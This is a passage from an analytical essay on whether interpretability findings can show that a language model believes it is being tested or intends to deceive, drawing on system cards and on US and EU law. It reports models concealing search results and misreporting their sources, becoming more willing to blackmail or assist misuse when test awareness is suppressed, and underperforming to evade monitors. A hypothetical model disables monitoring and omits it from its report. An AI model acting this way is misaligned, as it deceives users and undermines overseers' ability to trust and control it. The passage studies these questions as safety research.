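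A representationalist would therefore want two kinds of evidence that direction 4,112 is a belief about being tested. The direction should respond to tests and not just to artificial writing, and suppressing it should change behaviour in ways that make sense if the model no longer takes the conversation for a test. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest four requirements for a belief in a language model. Williams and colleagues report that a representation can meet these requirements to different degrees. If so, some claims that a model believes something will be partly right.

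### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers wants research into internals to target attitudes directly. He calls this propositional interpretability and compares it with a problem David Lewis set in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes and desires from all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson had posed a similar problem using only facts about behaviour. For a neural network, we would start from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment.

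The long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. In Chalmers's example, a chess program has the goal of winning and judges, with probability 0.8, that it will win if it moves its queen to a certain square. It then forms the goal of making that move, and makes it. To show deception, a log would need similar entries, recording that the model judges a claim to be false, has the goal of getting the user to believe it, and judges that a certain reply would achieve this.

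No existing method comes close to producing such a log. Chalmers describes one success with a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. They built probes to detect from its activations whether a given square held a black piece. When they altered the activations to correspond to a white piece, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence of something like a belief about the board, because the network both carries the information and uses it to choose moves. But training such a probe requires examples where the researchers already know the truth, and it is not obvious how to do the same for goals.

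Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of things to look for, but they are better at finding concepts than attitudes. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found a "sycophancy" feature that was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers observes that someone can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept. The feature may reflect a trait of the model, as a raised voice reflects anger. The model might also have had an explicit goal of being sycophantic, but the results didn't show that it did. The same doubt applies to any feature labelled "deception".

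Many people deny that AI systems have minds, and Chalmers tries to avoid that dispute by using a broader notion of attitude. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, though few would say that it has beliefs or desires. Researchers likewise wouldn't have to decide whether a model has a mind before looking for a goal of misleading the user, but they would have to show that the state they found works like a goal.

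### A feature for holding back one's thoughts

Developers already use attitude words when they report findings about features. They publish these findings in system cards, which describe a model and the tests it went through. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 contains an unusually detailed example.

Anthropic had an early version of a model talk to another AI model, which played the user and invented the results of the early version's web searches. The early version was told in its instructions that the user would not see these results. When it searched for news about interpretability research, it received false reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. It ignored them and wrote a cheerful summary of progress in the field, which it based on what it had learned in training but presented as what it had found.

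The researchers then examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder that had about three million features. A feature related to prompt injections (text planted in a document or web page to take control of a model) was active on the search results. Before and during the reply, features that the researchers had labelled "ignoring prompt injections", "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations" were active. They had chosen these labels by looking at the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

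Anthropic concluded that the model had recognised the reports as a prompt injection, which may have influenced its decision to leave them out, and that it had internally regarded the omission as "a form of concealment or deception". The company also found the same pattern in a number of training transcripts, including one in which the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters.

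It is doubtful whether the reply about interpretability meets the standard definition of deception. A real user would probably have formed a false belief about what the search had found. But the reports were false, so leaving them out protected the user from a worse mistake. Activity in the "holding back" feature is consistent with the model trying to mislead the user, and also with it only following its training to disregard suspicious text.

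The activations alone also don't justify the word "regarded". The feature might track replies that conceal something, as the sycophancy feature tracks sycophantic ones, without the model judging that it was concealing anything. Anthropic describes monitoring the features in this investigation but not suppressing them, so a representationalist would have evidence about what information the model represented but little about how the model used it.

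The researchers collected some behavioural evidence by giving the model the transcript and having it continue a document analysing the conversation. In 12 of 30 samples, it mentioned that the reply could seem uncooperative or deceptive, though it mostly judged the reply an appropriate way to resist a prompt injection. This shows that the model can classify such a reply as deceptive when it writes as an outside analyst, but it is weaker evidence of how the model regarded the reply while producing it.

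Another finding in the same card shows that a feature's label can mislead. Anthropic tracked a "fraud/deception" feature that responded to descriptions of scams, often ones involving a false identity. The feature was also active when users asked the model to play a human character, even in a harmless call-centre training exercise. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been checking whether the role play was deceptive so that it could refuse if it was, but cannot rule out that the model regarded the role play as deceptive. A simpler possibility is that the feature represents pretending to be someone else, which both fraudsters and actors do.

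Even a correct label, such as "conceals information", would not tell a developer whether to remove a circuit. Williams and colleagues imagine one circuit that hides dangerous abilities from regulators and another that withholds the home addresses of public figures. The label fits both, but a developer should remove the first and probably keep the second.

### Suppressing the representation of a test

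Developers have more evidence about whether a model uses its representations of being tested. The newsletter Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported that this model, which Anthropic released in 2025, said it was being tested or refused to answer about 13% of the time. Representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" also grew stronger during its training. Anthropic found that inhibiting the model's representations of being evaluated made it mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour.

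Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 after removing parts of the training that it suspected made models more alert to tests. The researchers took some directions from the sparse autoencoder and obtained others by comparing activations on pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the model as an AI being tested through a simulated conversation, and the second as an AI having a conversation. During the tests, the researchers pushed activations in the middle layer away from these directions by a quarter of the activations' average size. As a control, they did the same with random features.

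| Type of test | Effect of inhibiting the directions |
|---|---|
| Automated audits of many behaviours | Modestly more misaligned behaviour, but random features had a similar, weaker effect |
| Sabotaging research; framing someone for a crime | No change |
| Blackmail | Slightly more with some directions, and none with random features |
| Resisting instructions to mislead users; sycophancy | Worse with several directions and better with some, while random features sometimes mattered as much |
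| Biology questions | No significant change |

The random features show that part of the effect came merely from disturbing the model. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being evaluated affected Opus 4.5's behaviour noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5's, but noted that the two experiments used different directions and tests. The results are reasonably good evidence for this conclusion about how much the models use that awareness.

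The company also inferred that being evaluated was less salient to Opus 4.5. This is harder to justify, because the new model might represent tests just as strongly but rely less on that representation when it acts, or the researchers might have missed the direction that matters. One direction they used separates fictional scenarios from real ones, and a model can recognise fiction without thinking that anyone is testing it.

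The 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 suggests that a model can contain information that has little effect on its behaviour. Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that awareness of evaluation has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. If carrying information about something is enough to represent it, the model may well represent that it is being tested. Someone who thinks a belief must also guide action would have to be more cautious about saying that the model believes this.

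Intervening on a direction does not always reveal what it represents either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of the same experiment on that model. Inhibiting the representations made the model modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions. Anthropic considered that the model may be more likely to assist with misuse in real conversations than its test results suggest, or that checking whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, including with real users.

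Mowshowitz thinks it should not be very hard to find out which is right. One way would be to measure the same directions on real attempts at misuse. If they are just as active there, they probably represent something broader than tests, such as a suspicious request. Inhibiting them would then make the model less suspicious rather than less aware of a test, and its behaviour afterwards would be a poor guide to what it does with real users.

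According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, internal evidence indicated awareness of being tested in about 29% of audit scenarios, so behaviour in the other 71% is a more reliable signal. But that figure depends on how active a direction must be to count, and on whether researchers found every relevant direction. The model may also have represented some of the other scenarios as tests in a way they did not measure. According to the same notes, inhibiting directions related to testing and monitoring increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception.

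### What models write about being tested

Some models reason in words before they answer, and this written reasoning, or chain of thought, is another kind of evidence. It is an output, but developers often read it as a guide to what the model is thinking. Its statements are already worded as attitudes, such as "this looks like a test".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses this evidence to measure "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it rather than only about the task. OpenAI counts this as oversight gaming if the model also acts on it in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. Six days after publishing the card, the company revised the section on metagaming to emphasise that it currently measures only what the model puts into words.

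The qualification matters because a model can represent a test without mentioning it. Chalmers notes that written reasoning often gives an inaccurate account of a model's internal processes and probably leaves out important attitudes. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment besides reading a model's written reasoning.

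Examining a model's activations is an obvious way to look for deception or test awareness, but its practical value is still uncertain. Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic approaches can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly. The auditing games also gave mixed results.

### Does the company know?

Suppose a model used by the public aims to mislead people on some subject, and activity along direction 4,112 realises this aim. The developer's staff have recorded that the direction is active but don't know what it does. They know about the aim de re, as direction 4,112, but don't know de dicto that the model aims to mislead people, so they have no reason to warn anyone.

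This is more complicated for a company, because its knowledge may be spread among many people. One engineer may know that direction 4,112 is active in conversations about a certain product, while a researcher on another team has established that the direction represents an aim to mislead the user. If they never talk, nobody at the company knows that the model aims to mislead its users about the product.

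American courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by using several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had failed to report it. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew, and the appeals court approved. On that approach, the company in our example might count as knowing both facts even though no employee had connected them. Other courts have refused to combine innocent employees' knowledge to establish an intent to defraud.

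But combining what employees know cannot supply a bridge principle that none of them has. If nobody has found out what direction 4,112 represents, the company has many measurements but does not know the model's aim, whichever way the court attributes employees' knowledge to the company.

A company also can't safely protect itself by refusing to find out. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they believe a fact is very likely true and deliberately avoid learning of it. A developer that strongly suspects what direction 4,112 does and cancels an experiment to avoid confirming it is in a much worse position than one that has not yet studied the direction.

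Whether the company has to report anything depends on how the law describes the event. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by harms such as death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can recognise these harms without deciding what its model believes or intends. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, comes closer to using words for beliefs and intentions. It requires developers to report certain incidents within 15 days of discovering them, including those in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

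An active "deception" feature would not by itself be such an incident, because the model must also act to subvert its controls. A harder case is a model that disables a monitoring program and then leaves this out of its account of the work. If "deceptive techniques" means techniques that predictably mislead people, logs of the model's actions might be enough evidence that it used them. If the phrase requires an intention to mislead, internal evidence could matter a great deal, and the developer and the state might disagree about when the developer discovered the incident.

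The California law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from a developer's models. Suppose a developer announces that it has found no evidence of deception, even though a feature it labels "deception" was active during an incident that raised such risks. The announcement may be fair if the feature also responds to innocent role play, but readers can't judge that without knowing about the feature.

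A developer's report is therefore more informative if it separates the measurement from its interpretation. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic printed examples of the texts that most strongly activated the features it discussed, so readers can judge whether "holding back one's true thoughts" is a good label. A developer should also say how it chose its methods, since Mahale found that reasonable choices can lead to different descriptions of the same model. Outside researchers who know more about a feature than the developer could then recognise what the measurements mean.
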